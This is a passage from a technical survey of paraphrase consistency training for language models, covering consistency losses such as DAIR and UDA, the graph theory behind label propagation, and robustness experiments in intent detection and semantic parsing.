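| Word prediction and consistency | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Same, comparing the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Consistency only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

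The combined training raised consistency by 5.8 percentage points and accuracy by 1.8. Word prediction alone accounts for 2.7 points of the consistency gain and 1.3 points of the accuracy gain, so the consistency loss added about 3 points of consistency and half a point of accuracy. The loss was more useful when it compared only the candidate answers, which leaves BERT's predictions for the rest of its vocabulary mostly unaffected.

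Consistency training without word prediction produced the most consistent version of BERT, but that version was less accurate than always choosing the most common answer. The model had not collapsed completely, since it still gave different answers to the two paraphrases in about a fifth of the pairs, but it had lost much of its ability to recall facts.

The improvement is notable because the test relations and their patterns were all new to the model. However, it didn't carry over to question answering. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned the more consistent BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on Gan and Ng's paraphrased questions and the originals. It did about as well as ordinary BERT on both.

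### Comparing losses instead of predictions

Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, propose comparing how well the model does on the two inputs instead of comparing its predictions. If ℓ is the loss on the original and ℓ′ the loss on the altered copy, their method, DAIR, minimizes

½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ(√ℓ − √ℓ′)².

In the earlier example, if the correct label is "positive", the losses are 0.105 and 0.511. The last term, before multiplying by λ, is (0.325 − 0.715)² = 0.152.

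The square roots make the penalty weak while both losses are large. If the losses are 4.0 and 4.4, the penalty is about 0.01, but if they are 0 and 0.4, it is 0.4. The model can therefore learn mainly to answer correctly early in training. A simpler penalty, |ℓ − ℓ′|, would be 0.4 in both cases. In a test on handwritten digits, a model trained with this simpler penalty became a random classifier when λ was large.

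DAIR only requires the model to give the correct answer the same probability on both inputs, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. It therefore also works when the two inputs have different correct answers. For example, if a program changes the destination in a conversation about booking a train, the model should record the new destination. A KL loss would push the model to record the same destination for both conversations.

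Huang and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks of this kind. In the first, the model had to track what a user wanted during a conversation. They scrambled the names in the training conversations, for example turning "cambridge" into "bmcedrgia", and tested the model on conversations with unfamiliar names. In the second, the model answered questions about pictures with a relevant object removed, such as one of two zebras when the question was how many zebras there were. The flip rates here again count only correct answers that became wrong.

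| Training | Accuracy, new names | Flip rate, new names | Accuracy, edited pictures | Flip rate, edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 48.4% | 17.9% | 45.9% | 42.1% |
| Plain augmentation | 53.1% | 16.5% | 48.3% | 43.7% |
| With KL loss | 40.5% | 17.0% | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| With DAIR | 56.1% | 11.0% | 49.8% | 28.4% |

DAIR did clearly better than plain augmentation on both tasks. The KL loss failed here, but that is weak evidence about paraphrases, which are supposed to keep the same answer. Another test, in which the removed object was irrelevant to the question, is closer to paraphrasing. The flip rate was 4.6% with plain augmentation, 4.2% with the KL loss and 3.9% with DAIR, and accuracy on ordinary questions was between 64.6% and 64.8% for all three. With a higher λ, DAIR kept up to 98% of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by 6 to 7 percentage points.

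A consistency term seems to help most when the test data is altered in ways the training data doesn't cover. When Huang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on slightly rotated images and tested it on images rotated by any angle, DAIR and the KL loss both improved on plain augmentation. Neither helped when the training images also covered every angle. Huang and colleagues suspect this pattern holds in general, but none of their experiments used paraphrases.

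### Results against plain augmentation

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared data augmentation with a consistency loss on reworded instructions. Sadrieh fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each training task came with several wordings of its instructions, and the test used new tasks and new wordings. One version of each model trained on all the wordings in random order. Another trained with an added Jensen–Shannon loss, averaged over all pairs of wordings with the same expected answer.

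Random order gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The consistency loss gave the best results on every measure for Llama-3.1-8B, but for both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. On the Llama models, it brought the predictions for the training wordings closer together than any other method did. This advantage disappeared on the new tasks and wordings.

Part of the problem may be that a consistency loss needs several wordings of the same example in one batch, which leaves room for fewer different examples. Sadrieh found that batching the data this way usually lowered accuracy even without a consistency loss. For 57% of the parameters in one Llama model, at least two wordings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging these pushes cancelled about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh also tuned the weight of the consistency loss on only one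 model, so the others might have done better with a different value.

Fabbri and colleagues got mixed results from a consistency loss when they fine-tuned summarization models on 10 or 100 labelled documents. They stopped the gradient through the original document and set λ to 0.1 for 10 documents and 0.5 for 100. The loss helped most on two datasets whose summaries mostly use new wording instead of phrases from the document. For models already trained to summarize Wikipedia articles, plain augmentation worked best in most of the 100-document tests.

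In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020) tested the consistency loss with even less labelled text. They fine-tuned BERT models on ten examples per label for three kinds of customer and film review and a task about medical trials. Adding a KL loss between the model's predictions for each labelled text and for an altered copy improved on ordinary fine-tuning in every case except back-translation of the medical text, possibly because the translation models had not been trained on scientific writing.

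Randomly replacing 30% of the words worked as well as back-translation on the reviews, and it also helped on the medical task. The gains in accuracy therefore didn't require good paraphrases. But Lowell and colleagues compared the consistency loss only with training on the original texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether copying the labels onto the altered texts would have worked as well. The gains were larger when they also applied the consistency loss to unlabelled texts, which is possible because the loss doesn't use labels.

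## Consistency training on unlabelled text

Because a consistency loss doesn't use the correct label, developers can apply it to text that nobody has labelled. Such text is usually plentiful, while labelling takes people time. Xie and colleagues did this with a method called Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA). With 20 labelled film reviews and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, UDA produced a classifier about as accurate as one trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. Xie and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not test whether the classifier gave the same answer to paraphrases.

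### How UDA works

For BERT models, each training step uses 32 labelled texts and 224 unlabelled ones. A translation system back-translates each unlabelled text through French. The step then runs as follows:

1. The program calculates the usual loss, −log p(y | x), on the labelled texts.
2. The model predicts label probabilities for each original unlabelled text. The program stops the gradient through these predictions, so they act as fixed targets.
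3. A confidence mask drops every unlabelled text whose most probable label has a probability of β or less.
4. The program sharpens the remaining targets, which moves them closer to certainty.
5. The model predicts label probabilities for each paraphrase, and the program calculates the cross-entropy between the target and this prediction.
6. The program adds the two losses and updates the model.

If u is an unlabelled text and u′ its paraphrase, the total loss is

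L = average over labelled (x, y) of [−log p(y | x)] + λ · average over u of 1[max_k p(k | u) > β] · CE(p_τ(u), p(u′)),

where CE is the cross-entropy and p_τ(u) is the sharpened target. Xie and colleagues set λ to 1 for text. Sharpening uses the same formula as low-temperature sampling, with τ as the temperature.

Suppose β = 0.8 and τ = 0.4, the settings for small images, and the model gives an unlabelled review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The review passes the mask, and sharpening raises the target to about 0.996. If the model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and training pushes the paraphrase's prediction towards "positive". The mask would exclude a review with a probability of 0.6, but it lets through confident mistakes as well as confident correct answers, and sharpening makes a mistake's target more extreme.

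With so few labelled texts, a model can memorize them long before it learns much from the unlabelled ones. UDA can therefore skip any labelled text if the model already assigns its correct label a probability above a threshold, which rises to 1 during training. Xie and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, using 2,500 labelled reviews, 6 million unlabelled ones and a network without pretraining. The error rate was 50.81% without the threshold and 41.35% when the threshold rose mostly near the end of training. Ordinary training on the labelled reviews gave 50.80%, so the consistency loss seems to have helped here only when the threshold was used.

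### Accuracy with few labels

The table shows error rates on IMDb with 20 labelled reviews. The unlabelled text was the rest of IMDb's training set and a separate collection of unlabelled reviews.

| Starting model | Labels only | UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT-base | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT-large | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| BERT-large with further pretraining on IMDb | 6.50% | 4.20% |

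BERT-large trained on all 25,000 labels had an error rate of 4.51%. The best UDA model had a lower error rate, but it also had extra pretraining on film reviews. Without it, UDA came within 0.3 percentage points of full training while using about a thousandth of the labels.

Further pretraining and UDA partly substitute for each other, since both learn from the same unlabelled reviews. On five-star Yelp reviews with 2,500 labels, UDA reduced BERT-large's error rate from 38.90% to 33.54%. After further pretraining, UDA reduced it only from 32.39% to 32.08%. BERT-large trained on all 650,000 labels had an error rate of 29.32%.

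Other researchers got less impressive results from UDA. *USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 methods of learning from unlabelled data. *MixText* (2020) used UDA as a baseline for a new method, with 5,000 unlabelled reviews per class and only the first 256 tokens of each review. Xie and colleagues had kept the last 512 tokens because the later part of a review was more useful. Lowell and colleagues repeated the IMDb experiment with BERT and 20 labelled reviews.

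| Experiment | Error, labels only | Error, UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, BERT-base | 18.4% | 5.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20.6% | 9.4% |
| *MixText* | 32.5% | 21.8% |
| Lowell and colleagues | 41.0% | 8.9% |

UDA helped in all four experiments, but the error rates vary widely even without it. This may be partly due to luck in choosing the labelled examples. Lowell and colleagues trained on five different sets of 20 labelled Amazon reviews, and with ordinary training, the best set gave an accuracy 17.8 percentage points higher than the worst. Adding unlabelled text made the results depend less on which reviews were labelled.

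UDA sometimes made models less accurate on other datasets. Wang and colleagues found that with 40 labels on AG News, it raised the error rate from 15.0% to 18.7%. On Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, it raised the error rate from 50.3% to 58.2% with 250 labels, but lowered it from 47.0% to 42.2% with 1,000. UDA probably does harm when a model with too few labels makes many confident mistakes on the unlabelled text, because it then trains the model to repeat them on the paraphrases.

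### How labels spread through a graph

Xie and colleagues use a graph to explain UDA's success. Each point, or node, is a text, and a line, or edge, joins two texts if the generator could rewrite one as the other. A connected component is a group of texts linked by chains of edges, with no edge to any text outside the group.

Suppose a generator can rewrite "a dull film" as "a boring film", "a boring film" as "a boring movie", and "a boring movie" as "a tedious movie". If a person labels "a dull film" as negative, data augmentation copies the label one step, to "a boring film". A consistency loss on unlabelled text also penalises different predictions within each later pair, so the label can spread along the chain to "a tedious movie".

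In an illustration with 15 texts, 4 of them labelled, data augmentation determines the labels of 7 texts with a simple generator and 9 with a more varied one. UDA determines the labels of 10 texts with the simple generator and all 15 with the more varied one.

To calculate how many labels are needed, let P_i be the probability that a randomly chosen text belongs to component i, and suppose that people label m random texts. A new text falls in component i with probability P_i, and all m labelled texts miss that component with probability (1 − P_i)^m. The chance that the new text's label can't be inferred is therefore

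Σ_i P_i (1 − P_i)^m.

For example, suppose there are three components and five labelled texts.

| P_i | P_i (1 − P_i)⁵ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Total | 13.2% |

If a better generator adds an edge between the two smaller components, they merge into one component whose probability is 0.5. The total falls to 2 × 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Without that edge, it would take ten labelled texts to do as well. The theoretical argument for varied paraphrases is that each new edge between components reduces the need for labels.

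The theorem also states that, with k components, a number of labels proportional to k/ε is enough to reduce the chance of failure to about ε. The published proof treats components of equal size as the worst case, which is wrong when there are many labels. With ten labels, two equal components give a 0.1% chance of failure, but components with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 3.5%, because the labelled texts often miss the rare component. The conclusion still holds because, with m labels, each component adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the chance of failure, so the total is at most k/(m + 1).

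### Do paraphrases satisfy the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that a rewrite always keeps the original's label, that it could occur among the unlabelled texts, and that the generator could turn it back into the original, but back-translation fits none of these assumptions well.

The assumption about labels is the most fragile, because a single bad edge can join a positive component to a negative one. Both labels can then spread through the merged component, so a labelled text no longer determines the labels of the others. A series of small changes can have the same effect, for example from "excellent" to "good", "decent", "mediocre" and "poor". If the assumption is taken literally, random sampling breaks it completely, because a translation model usually gives every word at least a tiny probability. The model could in principle rewrite any text as any other, which would put all texts in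 a single component.

Back-translations contain fewer rare words than human writing, so they can differ from anything in the unlabelled data. This also makes them hard to reverse, because a system that readily replaces a rare word with a common phrase may almost never do the opposite.

Later theories have weaker requirements. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, allow a few neighbouring examples to have different labels. Instead of complete components, they assume a property called expansion. If V is a small set of examples from class i, and N(V) contains every example that shares a possible altered version with a member of V, then

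P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P_i(V), 1), with c > 1.

For example, suppose that c = 3 and a first classifier mislabels 10% of a class. Those mistakes and their neighbours together cover at least 30% of the class, so at least 20% of the class is correctly labelled neighbours. A second classifier that must give neighbours the same label will agree with more of the first one's labels if it corrects the 10% than if it also mislabels the 20%.

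Wei and colleagues require expansion over all possible examples and don't expect it to hold within a training set, where the examples are too far apart. Their argument therefore relies on the network also being consistent on texts it hasn't seen. Their evidence that expansion is realistic comes from generated images, which are easier to alter gradually than sentences.

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) weight each edge according to the probability that its two ends are altered versions of the same original, so a very improbable mistranslation has little effect. They assume that edges between classes are rare, but allow a class to consist of several unconnected groups. Their theorem concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two versions of the same example and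 different vectors to unrelated examples. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses more common versions of the loss and also finds that the graph needs to be closely connected.

### Replacing words at random

Lowell and colleagues also tested whether UDA needs paraphrases when unlabelled text is available. They used the same review and medical tasks as in their experiments on labelled text alone, and again compared back-translation with replacing about 30% of the words at random. Random replacement usually made the text ungrammatical and sometimes changed its correct label.

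In the medical task, the model used sentences from medical trial reports to predict whether a treatment had increased, decreased or not significantly changed an outcome. For the reviews, the table shows accuracy, and for the medical task it shows F1, a score that both missed cases and false alarms lower.

| Task | Labels only | UDA, back-translation | UDA, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 59.0 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
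| Yelp | 72.6 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Amazon | 64.7 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Medical trials | 57.1 | 49.6 | 63.1 |

Random replacement worked about as well as back-translation on reviews. On the medical task, random replacement raised F1 by 6 points, while back-translation lowered it by 7.5. Using more text made back-translation more harmful. When Lowell and colleagues applied the consistency loss only to the labelled medical examples, back-translation lowered F1 by only 1.7 points.

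These results are hard to reconcile with the original graph argument. If any word can replace any other, every text can become any other text of the same length, so they all belong to one component whatever their labels. A weighted graph fits the results better, because a long review usually contains many signs of its sentiment, and replacing a third of the words leaves most of those signs in place. Lowell and colleagues suggest that the random words act as noise that stops the model from relying too heavily on individual words.

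In Xie and colleagues' experiment on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, paraphrasing by back-translation worked better than random word replacement. Back-translation reduced the error rate from 50.80% to 41.35%. Random replacement achieved almost four-fifths of that reduction, lowering the rate to 43.38%.

The quality of rewrites may matter more when a few words determine the label. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) used FixMatch to train classifiers to recognize harmful requests to language models. FixMatch is similar to UDA, but it treats the most probable label as certain instead of sharpening the probabilities. With 200 labelled examples, FixMatch with back-translation had almost the same F1 as training on the labelled examples alone on one test set (0.746 compared with 0.748), but a lower F1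 on another (0.546 compared with 0.642).

They then had language models replace suspicious phrases with ones that kept the same harmful intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. This raised F1 to 0.783 and 0.670. But back-translation did better when the classifier judged the language model's responses instead of the requests, partly because the small models that wrote the targeted paraphrases sometimes produced poor paraphrases.

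### Paraphrases and named entities

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling each one as, for example, a person, place or organization. The model labels every word, so a consistency loss can't simply compare the labels word by word if a paraphrase has reordered, added or removed words.

Lowell and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing words without moving them, using either random words or words that BERT suggested for the context. With 200 labelled news sentences, F1 rose from 75.2 to 76.4 with random words and to 78.9 with BERT's suggestions. But a replacement can change the correct label, as when BERT replaced a footballer's name, "Antoine", with "he". On abstracts of medical trials, both kinds of replacement reduced F1, from 65.7 to 59.4 with random words and to 62.3 with BERT's suggestions. Lay workers had labelled the training abstracts, while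 doctors had labelled the test abstracts, so consistency training may have reinforced the lay workers' mistakes.

In *Unsupervised Paraphrasing Consistency Training for Low Resource Named Entity Recognition*, Wang and Henao (2021) compared which types of name occur in a sentence and its paraphrase, regardless of position. If "Levy flew to Paris" becomes "Levy took a flight to Paris", both sentences should contain a person and a place.

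Their model gives a score to every possible sequence of labels for a sentence and converts the scores into positive weights. Let Q be the total weight of all sequences, and Q₋ₑ the total for sequences that contain no name of type e. The probability that the sentence contains at least one such name is

p_e(x) = 1 − Q₋ₑ / Q.

If Q is 100 and the sequences without a place have a total weight of 10, the model gives a 90% probability that the sentence mentions a place. The program can calculate both totals efficiently without listing every sequence. The consistency loss is the sum, over all types e, of the cross-entropy between p_e for the sentence and p_e for its paraphrase.

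This loss misses some errors. It can be small even when the model labels "Levy" as the place in one sentence and "Paris" as the place in the other, because both sentences contain a place. Most sentences with a wrong label sequence also had a type of name missing or wrongly added, but this was less often true of long sentences, so Wang and Henao left unlabelled sentences of more than 40 tokens out of the training.

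They back-translated news sentences through German. With 100 labelled sentences, their method scored 11.01 F1 points higher than training on labels alone, and 1.94 higher than SeqVAT, which perturbs word vectors. With many labelled sentences, SeqVAT sometimes did better. Back-translation consistently beat BERT's word replacements, but the two methods also used different consistency losses, so the quality of the rewrites may not be the only reason.

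### Accuracy and agreement between wordings

These experiments all measured accuracy or F1 on ordinary text, and none reworded the test examples to count how many answers changed. If a classifier's error rate on IMDb falls from 11.72% to 4.78%, its flip rate on paraphrases could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. UDA trains directly for agreement on paraphrases, so it may well lower the flip rate. But random word replacement, which doesn't reorder clauses, raised accuracy on reviews just as much, so a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned to handle paraphrases.

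A more recent method that also uses no labels did measure agreement between wordings. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) took questions from 11 datasets and put each into 4 to 15 prompt templates with the same meaning. If more than half of the templates led the model to the same answer, that answer became the training label for all of them. A consistency loss also moved the model's predictions for the other templates towards its predictions for the templates that gave the majority answer most confidently. Questions without a majority answer had no effect on training.

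Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. The table shows average changes for Qwen2.5-3B, in percentage points. Swarm distillation is an older method that trains the model to make similar predictions for different templates without first taking a vote.

| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 |
| Majority answer only | +11.68 | +8.36 |
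| Majority answer and consistency loss | +11.62 | +8.94 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the majority answers. The consistency loss added about half a point of F1 and nothing to average agreement. But majority answers are only useful if they are usually right. The model did very badly from the start on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and there the full method raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

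Hejabi and colleagues also trained on some templates and tested on others, using four datasets about whether one text follows from another. Training on five templates improved both agreement and F1 on five new ones. Using ten training templates instead of five usually helped further, though results on one dataset got slightly worse. The templates changed only the instructions around a question, and they were not chosen to make the model fail.

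## Paraphrase training for intent detection and semantic parsing

Voice assistants and database interfaces turn sentences into commands that a program can carry out. Paraphrases should produce the same command, but even a small edit can change the meaning and require a different one. Training on paraphrases made these systems more robust to the kinds of rewording in their training data but helped less with real users' wording.

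### Intents, slots and logical forms

*Robust Spoken Language Understanding via Paraphrasing* (Ray, Shen and Jin, 2018) gives an example from ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel: "i need a flight from chicago to san francisco on a thursday". The intent is the kind of thing the user wants, here a flight. The slots are the details needed to find one, such as the departure city, the destination and the day. Intent detection is ordinary text classification, but slot filling means labelling every word, including those outside any slot.

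A paraphrase keeps the intent label of the original. The slot labels may have to move, as they do in Ray and colleagues' rewording of the same request:

| Request | Departure city | Destination | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| i need a flight from chicago to san francisco on a thursday | word 6 | words 8–9 | word 12 |
| show all thursday flights from chicago to san francisco | word 6 | words 8–9 | word 3 |

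The cities happen to keep their positions, but "thursday" moves from twelfth to third. A program that copied the labels by position would leave "thursday" without a label.

A semantic parser produces a logical form, which is a formal expression that a database can evaluate. One possible logical form for this request is

λx. flight(x) ∧ from(x, chicago) ∧ to(x, san_francisco) ∧ day(x, thursday),

which means "find every x such that x is a flight, x leaves from Chicago, x goes to San Francisco and x is on a Thursday". It contains no word positions, so both requests have the same logical form. But every part of it has to be right. Swapping the two cities in the request keeps all the words and the intent, but reverses the trip. Similarity filters tend to miss such edits.

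Ray and colleagues avoided realigning slot labels by building paraphrases from requests that were already labeled. They replaced the details in each request with slot names, as in "i need a flight from [departure city] to [destination] on a [day]". They then treated two requests with the same intent and slots as paraphrases, and details from one could be inserted into the other. This method can wrongly pair requests with different meanings if an important word, such as "not", has no label.

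They used these pairs to train a paraphraser that helps an existing parser. When the parser's confidence in its output is below 0.8, the paraphraser rewrites the request in more familiar wording and the parser processes the new version. This raised intent accuracy only very slightly, from 87.95% to 88.16% with 500 labelled requests and from 96.47% to 96.58% with 4,500. A simpler paraphraser that only replaces words did slightly better with 500 requests, reaching 88.63%.

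### Building a parser from paraphrases

Paraphrases can also supply a parser's original training data. Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, wanted to build parsers for new databases that nobody had asked any questions yet. They started with the logical forms and collected the questions afterwards:

1. A developer writes a phrase for each property in the database, such as "publication date".
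2. A grammar combines these phrases into logical forms. It pairs each one with a clumsy English version, such as "article that has the largest publication date".
3. Crowdworkers paraphrase the clumsy version, for example as "what is the newest published article?"
4. The parser trains on the paraphrases and their logical forms.

Nobody has to write a logical form by hand, but a bad paraphrase still produces a wrong training example. Wang and colleagues collected 12,602 examples for seven databases, checked 140 of them, and found that 17% were inaccurate. For example, one crowdworker wrote about a three-star hotel instead of a three-star restaurant.

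Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) built a parser for recipes in the last 24 hours before the submission deadline to justify their paper's title, "Building a Semantic Parser Overnight". They wrote the seed phrases in less than half an hour, and crowdworkers wrote the paraphrases overnight. The parser answered 70.8% of its test questions correctly, compared with an average of 58.8% over all eight databases.

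These were same-generator tests, since the test questions were also crowd paraphrases of the grammar's sentences. Wang and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to make up their own questions about a calendar. The grammar could express only about half of them, and on those 95 questions the parser's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.4% on crowd paraphrases about the calendar.

They also tested a parser for US geography on GeoQuery, an existing collection of questions. It answered 56.4% of them correctly, while the best parsers of the time, which were trained on GeoQuery's own questions, got about 90%. Some of its mistakes came from associations in the paraphrases. For example, it had learned that "size" refers to population, so it misinterpreted a question about the size of California.

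### Crowd paraphrases and users' questions

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, investigated why parsers built this way do worse on independent questions. They separated two causes by writing the probability of a question x with logical form z as

p(x, z) = p(z) · p(x | z).

The grammar may produce a different mix of logical forms from the one users need, which changes p(z). People may also phrase a question differently when paraphrasing a clumsy sentence than when they want to know something, which changes p(x | z).

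Both differences were large. Negation ("state with no rivers") appears in 1% of GeoQuery questions and 55% of the examples from the grammar. The grammar also produced requests that nobody would make, such as the sum of the publication years of all papers on a topic. The parser got 78.7% of GeoQuery questions right when its training data included their type of logical form, and 10.7% when it didn't.

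For example, a crowdworker paraphrased "river that traverses california and that has the largest length" as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The original GeoQuery question was "What is the longest river in California?" The crowdworker's paraphrase is correct, but it copies the style of the source.

To measure the effect of phrasing alone, Herzig and Berant took the logical forms of the original questions and told 12 graduate students in language processing to paraphrase the grammar's version of each, changing the wording substantially. They then trained the same parser on different data and tested it on original questions from GeoQuery and from Scholar, a collection of questions about academic papers.

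| Training data | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Students' paraphrases of the same logical forms | 77.7% | 73.5% |
| Crowd paraphrases of the grammar's logical forms | 61.9% | 40.8% |
| Original questions, matched to logical forms by crowdworkers | 72.0% | 69.2% |

The parser lost about nine percentage points from phrasing alone, even with skilled paraphrasers. That is a little over a quarter of the average gap between the original questions and the crowd paraphrases. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the mix of logical forms, although the crowdworkers may also have written worse paraphrases than the students. Pretraining reduced the loss from phrasing. With GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context, the parser lost 13 points on GeoQuery and 11 on Scholar.

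Testing each parser only on questions from the same source as its training data would not have revealed any of this. Every parser scored above 80% on development questions of that kind, including the one that scored 40.8% on Scholar's original questions.

Herzig and Berant's alternative, shown in the last row of the table, starts from real questions without logical forms. For each question, a model picks the five most similar sentences from the grammar, and a crowdworker chooses the one that means the same thing or rejects them all. The model then retrains on these choices and tries again with the remaining questions. This cost $155, compared with $515 for the crowd paraphrases, and raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 70.6%. However, it needs real questions, which a new system may not have.

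### Six ways to reword a question

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, tested parsers trained on the original questions. They reworded test questions in six ways: inserting, deleting or replacing a function word such as "in"; replacing a content word; back-translating the question; and reordering it with a separate model. For the last three, they kept a rewording only if at least two of three crowdworkers agreed it had the same meaning. This removed 17% of the content-word replacements, 18% of the back-translations and 39% of the reorderings.

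The table shows how accuracy on GeoQuery changed for two of the three parsers. One is a standard sequence-to-sequence network, which takes the question and generates the logical form one symbol at a time. The other, Coarse2Fine, first generates a rough outline of the logical form and then fills in the details. The examples are rewordings of "what state is the largest in population".

| Change | Example | Sequence-to-sequence | Coarse2Fine |
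|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | in what state is the largest in population | 85.6% → 80.5% | 87.6% → 85.2% |
| Replace a content word | what state is the most in population | 85.7% → 65.0% | 87.4% → 70.9% |
| Back-translation | state with the largest population | 85.9% → 48.7% | 86.9% → 56.3% |
| Reordering | the largest population is in what state | 90.1% → 29.8% | 90.8% → 48.9% |

The starting accuracies differ because each row covers a different set of questions. Changing the whole sentence lowered accuracy much more than inserting a word, even though reordering kept most of the original words. A third parser, TranX, which uses grammar rules to produce only valid logical forms, showed the same pattern.

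When Huang and colleagues changed "major river" to "main river", all three parsers left out the condition that the river be major, apparently because they had linked that condition only to the word "major".

Other errors are less serious, because the test requires an exact match with the expected logical form. When "list job using sql" became "what kind of work do you have with sql", two of the parsers produced the right conditions but wrote one of them twice, which counted as a mistake even though it doesn't change the meaning. A few rewordings were also barely English, such as "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi". The true falls are therefore probably somewhat smaller than those in the table.

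To make the parsers more robust, Huang and colleagues applied the six operations to a random 20% of the training questions and added the results to the training data with the original logical forms. This improved Coarse2Fine's robustness on GeoQuery, ATIS and a set of questions about job listings, even though many of the added questions probably had the wrong logical form because nobody had checked them. The largest gains were on back-translations, reorderings and word replacements.

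Perturbing the word vectors during training hardly helped, except on the job listings. But the comparison favoured augmentation, because the six operations used to augment the training data had also produced the test questions.

Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of augmentation on accuracy for the original wordings. With all six operations, however, Coarse2Fine's accuracy on the original ATIS questions fell from 86.2% to 80.2%.

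### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Paraphrases with the wrong label did more harm in an Intel study of intent detection, *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System* (Okur, Sahay and Nachman, 2022). The dialogue system was a talking teddy bear that teaches basic mathematics to children aged five to eight. The researchers had 1,927 example utterances for one of its games, covering 14 intents such as agreeing, counting or asking for a number.

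They fine-tuned BART, a pretrained model that rewrites text, to produce 3, 5 or 10 paraphrases of each utterance. They then compared six methods of choosing which paraphrases to add. Three of these methods used an intent classifier trained on the original utterances. The table shows F1 on original utterances for four of the six methods. Without paraphrases, F1 was 95.59.

| Paraphrases added | 3 per utterance | 5 per utterance | 10 per utterance |
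|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.17 | 94.73 | 94.75 |
| All except those for five intents with short utterances | 97.70 | 97.61 | 97.86 |
| Those the classifier gave the original intent | 98.58 | 98.82 | 98.65 |
| The same, with a confidence of at least 0.9 | 99.19 | 99.37 | 99.43 |

Adding every paraphrase slightly lowered F1, but adding only those that passed the strictest filter raised it by nearly four points. Short utterances such as "yes" probably caused many of the problems, because they contain so few words to rephrase.

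The gain is surprisingly large. The filter keeps paraphrases that a model already classifies correctly and confidently, which is the opposite of what adversarial training does. Such examples have reliable labels but should teach the model little. The filter's classifier may also have been trained on utterances later used for testing, which would make the filtered scores too high.

Okur and colleagues tested only on original utterances, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to paraphrases. Such a filter could even reduce robustness by removing valid paraphrases that the classifier misclassifies.

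Paraphrases helped more when there was less training data. With ten paraphrases per utterance, the classifier needed about 15% of the original training utterances to reach an F1 of 80, compared with at least 35% without paraphrases.

### Training on four kinds of alteration

Speech adds other kinds of variation. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, built a toolkit called LAUG that alters users' requests in four ways:

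- It replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words, and sometimes replaces a slot's value, such as a city, along with its label.
- It writes a new request from the intent and slot values of the original.
- It converts the request to speech and back to text, which introduces recognition errors such as "lester" for "leicester".
- It adds disfluencies such as "um" and corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge".

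To keep the slot labels correct, LAUG searches each paraphrase for text that resembles the original values. It restores any value that has changed and discards paraphrases with missing or extra information. The paraphrases changed about three-quarters of the words, but annotators judged that about 97% kept the original meaning.

Liu and colleagues trained five models on altered requests, and all five improved. For two of the models, they also left out one kind of alteration at a time. The table shows BERT's F1 on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and local services. To score well, the model has to find both the intents and the slots.

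| Alteration in the test | Original data only | All four kinds added | Only the other three added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | 90.96 | 92.23 | 90.94 |
| Paraphrases | 88.51 | 89.45 | 88.62 |
| Speech recognition errors | 82.35 | 89.86 | 83.48 |
| Disfluencies | 85.98 | 92.71 | 85.22 |

Almost all of the improvement disappears in the last column, which is a held-out-generator test. For example, training on paraphrases, recognition errors and disfluencies did not improve performance on word changes. The other model, which was not pretrained, showed the same pattern except on paraphrases, where training on the other three kinds of alteration produced most of a small gain.

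The gain on paraphrases was also the smallest for BERT, at less than one point. Disfluencies were easier to fix, probably because they follow a few patterns. Corrections caused most of the drop in BERT's performance on disfluent input, and a model can learn to use the value after "sorry I mean".

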